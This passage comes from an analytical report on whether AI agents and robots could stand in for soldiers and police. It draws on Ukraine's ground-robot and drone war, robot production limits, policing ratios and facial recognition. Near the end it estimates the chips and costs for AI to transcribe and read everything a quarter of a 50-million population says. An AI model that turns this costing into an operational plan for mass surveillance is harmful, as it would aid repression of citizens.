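The number of employees that AI agents could match is larger than the number of agents, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40. One agent thus counts as 4.2 employees, and the range for the best models corresponds to between 33 million and 167 million agents working at once. The employee count is the relevant one for guard duty, because a post that someone must occupy day and night takes four or five people in shifts but only one AI, if its body can also run continuously.

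Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats the figure of nearly two billion as an upper bound because it assumes cheap models throughout. Even the best models cannot yet fully replace desk workers. In November 2026 Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee. The figure therefore counts today's agents, and a human-level AI may need several times as much computing power as one of them. Falling costs, however, increase the number of agents that can run. By Epoch's measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

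Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own benchmark, in which its GB300 system ran up to 60,000 DeepSeek agents per megawatt. At that rate, 41.4 million agents, one for every soldier and police officer, would need about 700 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of one large power station. With the best models, Li and Bye's ratios raise this to between 8 and 40 gigawatts. All the chips Epoch AI had counted when it published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw just over 10 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads.

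No single commander has all of these chips. Most of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading AI companies, and Epoch's import records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing manufacturers have sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A president of a smaller country who wanted a million AI police officers would probably have to buy chips abroad, which would take time, or run the officers in a foreign company's data centre, which would let that company switch them off.

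### Drones, ground robots and humanoids

Small flying drones are the only military robots that factories make by the million. Ukraine's government says the country built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot steers this kind using a camera on its nose and usually crashes it into the target. A basic one costs around $500, but that price depends on cheap Chinese parts, and countries that avoid them pay more. In late 2025 the Pentagon set out to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones, budgeting about $5,000 each in the first round and $2,300 in the last.

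Most of Ukraine's millions of drones in 2025 still needed a human pilot, so they can't be counted as AI soldiers. But they show that a country at war can build drones faster than it can train people. The same isn't true of ground robots. Ukraine's target for 2025 was 15,000, mostly simple vehicles for carrying supplies and the wounded, at very roughly $10,000 to $20,000 each.

Humanoid robots could in principle use the doors, stairs, vehicles and rifles that armies and police forces already have. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, most of them Chinese. One popular model, Unitree's G1, went on sale at $16,000. It is about 1.3 metres tall, weighs 35 kilograms, lifts two or three kilograms with each arm and runs for about two hours on a battery. An infantry soldier often carries more than 30 kilograms all day. Robots at this price are currently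 better suited to research than to military or police work.

The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2011 that recruiting and training a replacement for a dismissed member of the armed forces had cost about $52,800, or around $80,000 in 2026 prices. The same money would buy five G1s or 160 basic attack drones. The cost gap is widest in the most skilled jobs. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2019 that training a basic F-16 pilot costs $5.6 million, whereas further copies of an AI pilot need no training.

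The comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they are, because a soldier lasts longer. Spread over four years of service, $80,000 of recruitment and training comes to $55 a day before pay, food and equipment. A drone that flies once costs $500 for that flight, not counting the chips that run its mind or the people or robots that repair, load and transport it. Cheap drones mostly replace ammunition and are good value for that purpose, but using them to guard a checkpoint would be expensive.

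Production is a bigger obstacle to a large ground force than money. At the G1's price, 41.4 million humanoids would cost about $660 billion, around a quarter of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. A machine fit for the work might cost several times more and still be affordable over a decade or two. But at 13,000 a year, building that many would take more than three thousand years. If output doubled every year from 2025 and no robots broke down, the total would pass 41.4 million in 2036.

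### Sharing minds and replacing bodies

An army could use more robots than it has human-level AIs. A patrol robot can walk along a fence using a small onboard program and call on a more capable AI when it meets something unusual. If 10,000 robots each needed help 5 per cent of the time, an average of 500 would need it at any moment, and 600 AIs would almost always be enough if the robots' problems were unrelated.

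In a riot or an attack, however, all 10,000 robots may need judgement in the same minute. With 600 AIs, most of the robots would have to wait or fall back on the small program. Sharing AIs therefore saves computing power in quiet times but makes the force least capable in a crisis, unless it keeps computing power in reserve or takes it from other work. A government with its own data centres could, for example, pause its tax office's AIs for an afternoon. The robots also need a working radio or cable link to the AIs, which an opponent will try to cut.

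Most armies will probably run short of robot bodies before they run short of AI minds, which may become plentiful. The number of robots a factory can keep in service is its yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. A factory that makes 15,000 ground robots a year would sustain 75,000 if each lasted five years on quiet streets, but only 1,250 if each lasted a month at the front.

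Even without an enemy, humanoid robots would break down as their legs, gears and batteries wore out and dust got into their joints. If each lasted three years, a force of 41.4 million would need almost 14 million replacements a year to stay the same size, about a thousand times the world's output in 2025. Charging would also take robots off duty. Because an AI doesn't sleep, one robot that could run continuously could do the work of four or five people. If robots had to charge for two hours after every two hours of running, that work would take two of them, which is still fewer than the number of people needed, provided the robots work.

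### Robots that build robots

These production figures assume that people still staff the factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider what would happen if robots did all the work of making robots, including building the factories. The more robots there were, the faster they could make others, so output would grow exponentially until something else ran short.

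Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in stages. AI would first direct human workers, telling each one what to do next and redesigning the work around them, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with current physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, a system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. That last stage requires technology that doesn't exist, and a claim about human-level AI doesn't depend on it.

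If the number of robots doubled every year, 100,000 would become about 51 million in nine years, enough to change the military balance. The same growth would take eighteen years if the number doubled every two years, which would give other countries much longer to respond.

Whether the stock of machinery could double in a year depends on how quickly it can produce its own value. If that takes *k* years, and owners reinvest a share *s* of output in more machinery, the stock doubles about every 0.69 × *k*/*s* years. Rich countries have buildings and equipment worth roughly three years of their output. At that ratio, an economy with unlimited workers that reinvested all its output would double in about two years. To double in one year, the robots and factories would have to produce their own value in about 17 months. This is demanding but not absurd, because the three-year figure includes houses,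 offices and roads that a robot factory could mostly do without.

The formula also shows that an arms build-up slows growth, because a robot sent to the front makes no more robots. Suppose the system starts with 100,000 robots, can double yearly, and needs the same resources to make a fighting machine as a factory robot. If it puts half its output into fighting machines from the start, it will have made about three million of them after ten years. If it only expands for nine years and then makes nothing but fighting machines, it will make about 35 million in the tenth. So the industrial explosion mainly helps a ruler who can wait, and does little for one who expects a war in two years.

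During the Second World War, American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling four times in four years. Human workers did this, so production can grow very fast for a few years without full automation. But the United States was converting car plants, which is much faster than building new factories, and drawing on idle workers and existing mines. Even so, output rose by only about 12 per cent in the last of those years.

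Materials are the most obvious limit on how fast an AI force could grow. The small, strong motors in a robot's joints generally use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. When China restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot. A new mine takes more than 15 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the data company S&P Global. Robots could dig and build faster than people do, and much of the delay comes from getting permits and finance, which an authoritarian government could skip. But the robots would still have to find the ore and build the refineries. AI chip production already depends on the supply of one kind of memory, as Li and Bye's method assumes.

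Energy seems less of a problem for the robots themselves. If a humanoid used 500 watts around the clock, 41.4 million of them would draw about 21 gigawatts, well under 1 per cent of the world's average electricity use. Smelting the metal, making the batteries and running the data centres would add much more, and new power stations take years to build. Substitutes could ease some of these shortages. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, though such motors tend to be heavier or weaker, and a wheeled robot needs fewer motors than one with legs.

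Davidson and Hadshar's estimate also assumes AI that has taken over all mental work and may be far more capable than people, whereas this report considers human-level AI. Human-level AIs could do many times the engineering work of a normal company, but they might not shorten the tests that show whether a new gearbox lasts five years. The robots would also need hands good enough to wire a cabinet or free a jammed conveyor. Robot soldiers lack much the same skill today, so it would have to exist before the industrial explosion could begin.

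A build-up on this scale would be hard to hide. As a reader of Cold Takes pointed out, it would give people a warning and a chance to stop it. If a government were building the robots for its own army, the people with a chance to stop it would mainly be its rivals and citizens who could still object. They could watch for growing orders for magnets, gearboxes and batteries, which would have to increase years before the force was large.

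## What robots have done in combat so far

Most of the evidence on machines doing soldiers' work comes from the war in Ukraine. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have used flying drones and ground robots in larger numbers than anyone had before, and under jamming and gunfire, which are absent from drone races and simulated dogfights. People operate nearly all of these machines by remote control, so the war is better evidence about robot hardware than about AI soldiers. Most of the figures come from Ukraine's government and army, which have reasons to impress donors and discourage Russia.

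### Carrying supplies and the wounded

Ground robots in Ukraine mainly carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring back the wounded, across ground where Russian drones attack anyone who moves. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day. *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet that the Ukrainian government backs, gives the ministry's figures of 31,769 for November and 203,019 for the first eleven months of the year. The table combines these figures with the monthly counts up to August in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The September figure is the eleven-month total minus the other ten months.

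| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,940 | +20% |
| August | 25,143 | +26% |
| September | about 28,500 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

Missions more than quadrupled over the year, but growth had almost stopped by November. Autumn mud, Russian drones or a shortage of robots could explain the slowdown, though one slow month is weak evidence of a trend.

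These counts are more reliable than most wartime claims because units log each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a state body for defence technology, check the results. But missions also count towards ePoints, a scheme that gives units credit for equipment, so some of the growth may come from units recording trips they used to leave out. InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026) reports that the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and the start of June. That works out at a little over 60 missions per unit in both January and May, so nearly all the growth between those months came from more units using robots.

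In some places robots now do most supply and evacuation work. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that attacks with ground robots. He says robots do up to 80% of supply tasks and 90% of evacuations, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). The national share is probably lower, because the corps is one of the best equipped in the army.

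The robots don't last long. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a robot commander in the Khartiia brigade says that machines near the city of Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions and now survive three or four, because of mines and small attack drones. If every robot in the country lasted three and a half missions, November's missions would have used up about 9,000 of them, and the 15,000 that Ukraine aimed to build in 2025 would have lasted less than two months. Kupiansk is presumably worse than average, but even at the old survival rate, the army would need well over 2,000 new robots a month to keep the deliveries going.

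DW, the German broadcaster, followed a delivery by a robot called Dream. Two men loaded it at night. A Russian drone forced it to stop halfway to the front, and about an hour later the crew at the company's control point watched its cargo catch fire. The brigade's commander wasn't very worried, because the other deliveries had arrived and mechanics could probably repair the robot, which had already survived two hits. The same attack might well have killed a human driver.

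### Killing, holding ground and taking prisoners

Flying drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine's war with Russia, according to Ukrainian estimates. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides, and commanders put the figure as high as 80 per cent in some battles. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed, a figure that includes vehicles and guns as well as people.

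The drones have also changed what infantry can do. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, describes a "killzone" that once reached 15 kilometres from the front and is still widening, with Russian drones now common 30 kilometres back. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now performs just 10% of the tasks it did before the threat from the air became constant (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). This doesn't mean that robots do the other 90%, because drone pilots now do some of it and armies have presumably given up some tasks that became too dangerous, such as moving in large groups by daylight.

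Armed ground robots are much rarer than the ones that carry supplies. UNITED24 Media wrote in September 2026 that Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of assaults with them. The NC13 unit alone reports more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, plus 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). Even if other units did several times as many, such missions would number in the hundreds, compared with 203,000 supply and evacuation trips.

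A few of these operations did jobs that normally take infantry. Tucha reports that in 2025 Zinkevych's soldiers relied on one machine-gun robot to defend a position for 45 days. This is the best example so far of a machine holding ground, which is harder than destroying something and leaving. But a battery-powered robot can't fight that long unless someone recharges it and brings ammunition, so the position still depended on a crew nearby.

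Robots have also taken prisoners. In July 2025 pilots from the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade dropped an attack drone into a Russian trench, and a ground robot fired a rocket and then broadcast a message to the soldiers. They surrendered without meeting a Ukrainian soldier in the trench. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called it the first capture in any war by robots and drones alone. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to its robots. By comparison, Tucha reports that the Third Army Corps took at least 250 prisoners in one campaign in autumn 2026, so captures by robot remain rare. Robots can also capture only soldiers who want to live and believe that the machine's operator will let them surrender.

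That campaign, Operation Vivaldi, recaptured 176 square kilometres by the corps's count. Infantry and flying drones also took part, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was due to the ground robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* describes a new tactic used in the campaign, in which heavy drones carried explosive ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and dropped them there. Robots delivered this way avoid the minefields and watched roads near the front, where many others are lost.

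### The assault by 28 robots

The largest known attack by ground robots took place in late October 2026 near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. 24 Канал reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 robots, without infantry, against Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division by the Chornyi Zherebets river. Two had automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, and eighteen each carried two anti-tank launchers for use against light fortifications and vehicles. The other eight were filled with explosives and meant to blow up in the trenches. People drove all 28 remotely.

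Russian drones stopped the Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman. According to Russian accounts, the defenders used large numbers of first-person-view drones and dropped explosives from others. Most of the details, including the number of robots, come from Russian Telegram channels, which had a motive to exaggerate an attack that their side had beaten. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* treats the figures as unconfirmed. But video of the fighting exists, and Axe (2026) also concludes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won.

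Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. But the prices favour the defender. A simple supply robot costs $10,000 to $20,000, so 28 of them cost $280,000 to $560,000 without weapons. Russia could have used ten $500 drones against each robot for a total of $140,000. An attacker with more robots can accept that difference in cost for a while, particularly if the alternative is losing soldiers.

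24 Канал wrongly calls this the first assault to use only robots. Khartiia had carried one out in December 2024, and UNITED24 Media later interviewed the soldiers who ran it. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots in a successful local attack, with one distracting the defenders while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. This attack succeeded with three robots while an attack with 28 failed, which fits Davis's argument that gathering a large force invites more drones. It's weak support, however, because armies publicise their successes and we don't know how many small robot attacks failed.

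Even if the robots had reached the trenches, they might not have been able to take them. Reuters found that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or trench as an infantry team can. A robot can blow up a dugout, but someone still has to go round the corners, open doors, check who is alive and stay there afterwards. Reuters also noted that Ukraine doesn't make enough ground robots to send them in swarms, as it does with flying drones. Terrain also causes problems. A press photograph from November 2026 shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside a road near Kramatorsk. Hills and vegetation also block radio signals, so a ground robot is easier to cut off from its operator than a flying drone.

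A Ukrainian company that builds both ground robots and armoured vehicles says the robots complement the vehicles and don't replace them (Mukhina 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but Ukraine's shortage of armoured vehicles supports the claim. Robots had already carried out more than 100,000 missions, yet the army had only about a fifth of the armoured vehicles it needed to evacuate the wounded.

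Russia also uses ground robots and loses many of them, although Ukraine's figures differ on how many. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213. "Hit" may include robots that Russia later repaired, which would explain the difference. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If that's true, Russia could use robots to spare its soldiers only while it had enough robots, and an automated force with no human reserve would have gone without supplies.

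### The people behind each machine

In a robot assault "without soldiers", no soldiers cross the battlefield. Reuters found NC13's operators in a command centre, using handheld controllers and screens to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Mechanics in a workshop near the front prepared the next machines. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025), a reporter watches a planning officer follow a drone crew as it chases a Russian tank. The crew has to judge whether the tank is worth risking the drone on a one-way flight, and finally turns back with less than 20% of the battery left.

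Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes a reliable ratio of people to machines. A team that flies small attack drones commonly has two to four people, including a pilot, someone who prepares the explosives and often a second pilot who flies an observation drone. The team usually flies one attack drone at a time, so at any moment there are more people than machines. But it may use up a dozen drones in a day, which reverses the ratio. Ukraine could therefore plan to buy millions of drones without finding millions of pilots, and the number of drones a country buys is a poor guide to how many soldiers they replace.

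Zinkevych says that destroying a dugout and the infantry inside it would take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sends two explosive robots instead. For a rough estimate of the people saved, suppose the robots need two operators, a drone pilot to guide them, a planner, a mechanic and a driver to bring them forward. Those six people replace up to eight soldiers, so the army saves at most two people, but none of the six has to walk up to the dugout. They can also attack again the next day, while several of the eight soldiers might have been killed or wounded.

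AI does a few steps of this work by itself. For example, a Ukrainian National Guard unit scans a route with a laser and builds a three-dimensional map, and its robot then follows the route for almost 20 kilometres with no one steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew still watches for mines and Russian drones, which requires judgement. Someone also has to scan the route first, which is difficult where the enemy holds the ground.

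In the air, once a pilot has picked a target, some attack drones can follow it on their own for the last few hundred metres, when jamming is often worst. Ukraine has shot down a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 drone for the first time with an interceptor that UNITED24 Media describes as AI-powered.

| Step | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning the mission | People, with software that helps analyse battlefield data |
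| Loading, arming and repairing the machine | People |
| Driving a ground robot | Mostly people; AI on some routes scanned beforehand |
| Flying an attack drone | Mostly people; AI for the final approach on some models |
| Choosing whom to attack | People, in nearly all reported cases |
| Clearing a building or trench | Infantry |

Reports often don't clearly distinguish remotely operated machines from autonomous ones. Ганжа's headline says that some robots attack Russian positions on their own, but the article explains that this means without infantry. 24 Канал writes that the robots dropped behind Russian lines move "autonomously" to their targets, which could mean anything from following a programmed route to choosing a path around obstacles.

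Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to automate more, and they could do so quickly once the software is good enough. Of the six people in the dugout example, four (the two operators, the pilot and the planner) work at screens, where AI is strongest. An AI that could use the same camera feed and controls might take over their jobs without anyone redesigning the robot. The mechanic and the driver would be harder to replace because they work with their hands.

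### Fewer soldiers at the front

The Third Army Corps has set the clearest target for replacing soldiers. In June 2026 its deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said that Biletskyi had ordered that ground robots replace 30% of personnel at the front line by autumn. He hoped to reach 50% later (24 Канал, *НРК до осени мають замінити 30% людей на фронті*, 2026). By September Reuters was reporting a later deadline, with the aim now around one third by the end of the year.

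It is unclear whether the corps will meet it. Neither officer said how many troops the corps initially had at the front or how many it had withdrawn. The closest figure is NC13's claim to have replaced 6,000 people, which 24 Канал presents as machines replacing 6,000 infantrymen in the most dangerous places. But Zinkevych told Tucha that the number refers to people his unit didn't have to send on strike missions. If robot attacks spare the same group of eight twice, a week apart, that apparently counts as sixteen. At eight per strike, the more than 400 strikes that NC13 reports would account for about 3,200, so the total must also include other operations or a longer period. Because the figure measures danger avoided, an army could reach 6,000 without reducing its number of soldiers.

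A fall in the number of front-line troops would also be hard to interpret, because Ukraine is short of soldiers anyway and the robots are partly filling places that would otherwise be empty. Zhorin writes in *Ми знайшли вирішення проблеми з браком людей на фронті* (2026), a column for 24 Канал, that the army doesn't have one fully manned brigade. Livingstone reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) that front-line units often have 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have, and puts the overall shortfall at about 300,000. Around 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave in January 2026, according to the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

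The war in Ukraine is relevant to whether a smaller force can rely on machines. Livingstone describes sectors where at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, and attacks are stopped mostly by drones, mines, sensors and artillery. Fedorov said in February 2026 that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that advancing would become impossible at more than 200. By that benchmark, a defence with very few infantry was inflicting heavy losses but not quite enough to stop the advance. The Russian loss figure comes from Ukraine, and the benchmark is a guess about how many losses Russia would tolerate.

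But those 12 fighters rely on the drone crews, gunners, mechanics, drivers and planners of an army that includes about 2 per cent of Ukraine's people. Suppose an army of 100,000 has 20,000 soldiers in exposed positions and machines replace a third of them, about 6,700. If it takes three people in the rear to operate and maintain the machines that replace every five soldiers, the army needs about 4,000 extra crew and shrinks by less than 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the proportions seem plausible. Machines are replacing exposed infantry much faster than the human force as a whole, and an army like Ukraine's is still far from automated. If its operators and mechanics stopped work, most of the robots would be useless within days.

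Money also limits the replacement. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told the Associated Press (carried by PBS, 2026) that he could hit seven times as many military targets in Crimea if funds pledged by allies came faster. He has reason to choose a high figure because he is asking for money. Still, his claim suggests that his crews could use far more drones than they get, and that, at least in this campaign, the shortage of drones is worse than the shortage of operators.

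According to InternetUA, Biletskyi also told Reuters that ground robots, together with AI that analyses battlefield data, could free commanders from constantly calculating how many people they would lose, so they could plan bolder operations. The loss of 28 robots near Lyman was a disappointment, but commanders would have had a reason not to try again if they had lost 28 soldiers for no gain.

### The Pentagon's planned drone command

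The United States is reorganising its armed forces around similar machines. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, equal in rank to the headquarters that direct American operations in Europe and the Pacific (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command will advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services, with a planned start in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo two months after the announcement set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

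Ukraine turned to robots while it was under attack and short of soldiers. The United States is less likely to run out of infantry, so its plan suggests that armies will want these machines even without such an emergency. The new headquarters is weaker evidence about how many troops the machines will replace, because it will need its own staff and the word "autonomous" in its name doesn't specify how much the machines will decide for themselves.

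## Policing a population with machines

The robots that fight in Ukraine help with very little of what policing requires. An army can win a battle by destroying enemy vehicles and driving enemy soldiers away, but police have to control people who stay where they are. They need to be present in the streets, know who is doing what, and arrest particular people without killing them. They also need enough consent that most people obey when no officer is watching.

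### How many police or soldiers a population needs

Peaceful countries manage with small police forces. The United States had about 230 sworn officers per 100,000 people in the mid-1990s, Karp's world total is equivalent to 257, and the European Union has roughly 340. At these rates, a peaceful country of 50 million would have about 115,000 to 170,000 officers.

Controlling a population takes far more soldiers and police where many people resist. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argues that the size of the force needed depends on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of rebels. Most of the force guards places, checks people and cuts the rebels off from anyone who might feed or hide them, and that work grows with the population. The table lists some of his cases and applies their ratios to a country of 50 million people.

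| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Police in the United States | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 | 285,000 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 330,000 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 1,000,000 |
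| Northern Ireland | about 20 | 1,000,000 |

The highest ratio became a rule of thumb. The U.S. Army's counterinsurgency manual, quoted in an army article, gives 20 personnel per 1,000 residents as the usual minimum and 25 as the top of the normal range. The article traces both figures to Quinlivan. For a country of 50 million, the minimum would be 1,000,000 personnel, or 2 per cent of the population. Ukraine has about the same share of its people in active service during a full-scale war. But Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that having enough troops doesn't guarantee success.

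Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested the rule in 2011 on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant won somewhat more often, but he found no jump in success at 20 per 1,000 or at any other number. Manpower by itself predicted the winner poorly, which may be partly because governments send the most troops where they are doing worst.

Results vary even more among studies that count troops per insurgent rather than per inhabitant. A British defence ministry study of 34 conflicts, summarised in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), found that outnumbering the insurgents 10 to 1 gave a 47% chance of success, and outnumbering them 100 to 1 gave only 77%. In The Dupuy Institute's own analysis of 83 cases, governments with more than a 10-to-1 advantage nearly always won. So a million is a reasonable order of magnitude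 for a country with serious resistance, but a ruler might fail with a million or succeed with 300,000.

Machines could meet the rule with smaller numbers because they can work longer hours than people. A million people can keep about 240,000 posts occupied day and night, while robots that spent half their time charging could do it with about 480,000. The difference would be larger for a foreign occupier, because human soldiers have to go home between tours. By Quinlivan's arithmetic, an army with a third of its troops deployed in six-month tours gives each soldier only a year between tours, so keeping a million in place takes three million. Robots wouldn't need home leave, though they would need repairs and spare parts.

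Even 480,000 humanoid robots would be about 37 times as many as manufacturers shipped in 2025, and none of the robots shipped that year could do an officer's whole job. But AI is already good at some kinds of police work.

### Watching

AI does best at recognising people. In live facial recognition, a camera photographs passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used it to scan more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The software raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Officers spoke to six of the people it misidentified, each for under five minutes, and didn't stop the other four. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports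 that eight of the ten were Black, though the force said the sample was too small to show bias.

Ten errors in three million is a low rate, but it doesn't count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. It also depends on a short watchlist. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software in 2023 and found about one false match per 60,000 faces with a list of 1,000 people, but one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000, at the same setting. A stricter setting gives fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. A government that wanted to identify all 50 million inhabitants from their faces would get far more false matches, and would need other clues, such as phone locations, to tell which matches were right.

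The results also vary widely from place to place. Police in Croydon, south London, fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings for six months. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, or one for every 2,700 faces, with one false alert. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces but made no arrests as a direct result. At Croydon's rate they would have made about 180, so bad luck can't explain the difference. The railway watchlist may have been a poor match for the people who use those stations.

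Crime in the Croydon area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier, but the cameras probably account for little of that. The police made an arrest for every 35 minutes of scanning, which implies that they scanned for only about 100 hours over 24 operations, or a little over 2 per cent of the six months. The reported figures also don't compare the area with similar ones that had no cameras. The evidence for ordinary CCTV is better. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed forty years of studies in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent where authorities installed cameras, relative to comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime.

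The Croydon cameras ran in sessions of about four hours because a match is little use unless an officer is near enough to stop the person. Staff watched the alerts remotely while officers waited on the ground (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The force plans to put such cameras in the West End and to use more AI to analyse CCTV footage.

Recognising what people are doing is harder than recognising who they are. In 2024, including during the Paris Olympics, France tested software that looks for suspicious events on camera. An official evaluation found that the software was fairly good at spotting people in forbidden areas and poor at spotting abandoned bags. Of about 270 alerts for abandoned objects on the railways, 62 per cent were false and only 21 were useful. In October 2025 a gun-detection program at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's crisp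 packet for a weapon. Security staff cancelled the alert, but the message didn't reach everyone and police handcuffed the boy. Current AI models are probably better at interpreting a scene, though few police forces have published tests of them.

London's police can do this partly because most Londoners tolerate it. The Metropolitan Police says 85% of them support its use of face recognition, while *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which a majority had concerns about it. A person may want rapists caught and still worry about errors and privacy. The force also deletes the data of anyone who isn't on the list, and people can take it to court, as one man did, unsuccessfully, after officers wrongly detained him. People watched by an unpopular ruler's cameras would have no such reassurance.

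### Analysing, and the comparison with East Germany

A secret police force needs to know what people think as well as where they are. To find out, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and around 189,000 informers in 1989. In a country of 16.4 million, that was one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87. The combined total was 17 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to the counterinsurgency rule, even though East Germany had no insurgency. This total excludes the ordinary police, but most of the informers worked only part-time. At the same ratios, a country of 50 million would need about 280,000 staff and 580,000 informers.

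By a common estimate, the Stasi had files on four million East Germans, roughly a quarter of the population. Suppose a government ruling 50 million people wanted AI to read or listen to everything that a quarter of them, 12.5 million, said and wrote each day.

1. People speak about 16,000 words a day, according to a well-known study that fitted students with recorders. Counting the other side of each conversation as well, that is about 40,000 tokens per person, or 500 billion a day for everyone watched.
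2. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token. Reading 500 billion tokens a day therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each H100 chip achieved a fifth of its listed speed, about 940 chips would be enough.
3. Software would first have to turn the speech into text. At three and a half hours of talk per person, and with each chip transcribing a thousand times as fast as people speak, which the quickest current programs can do, this takes about 1,800 more chips.

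The total is under 3,000 chips. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $50 million a year, or $4 for each person watched. Covering the whole country would take about 11,000 chips, less than a thousandth of those operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The Stasi never came close to this much surveillance. Most of its files were thin, and it listened to only a small share of telephone lines at any one time.

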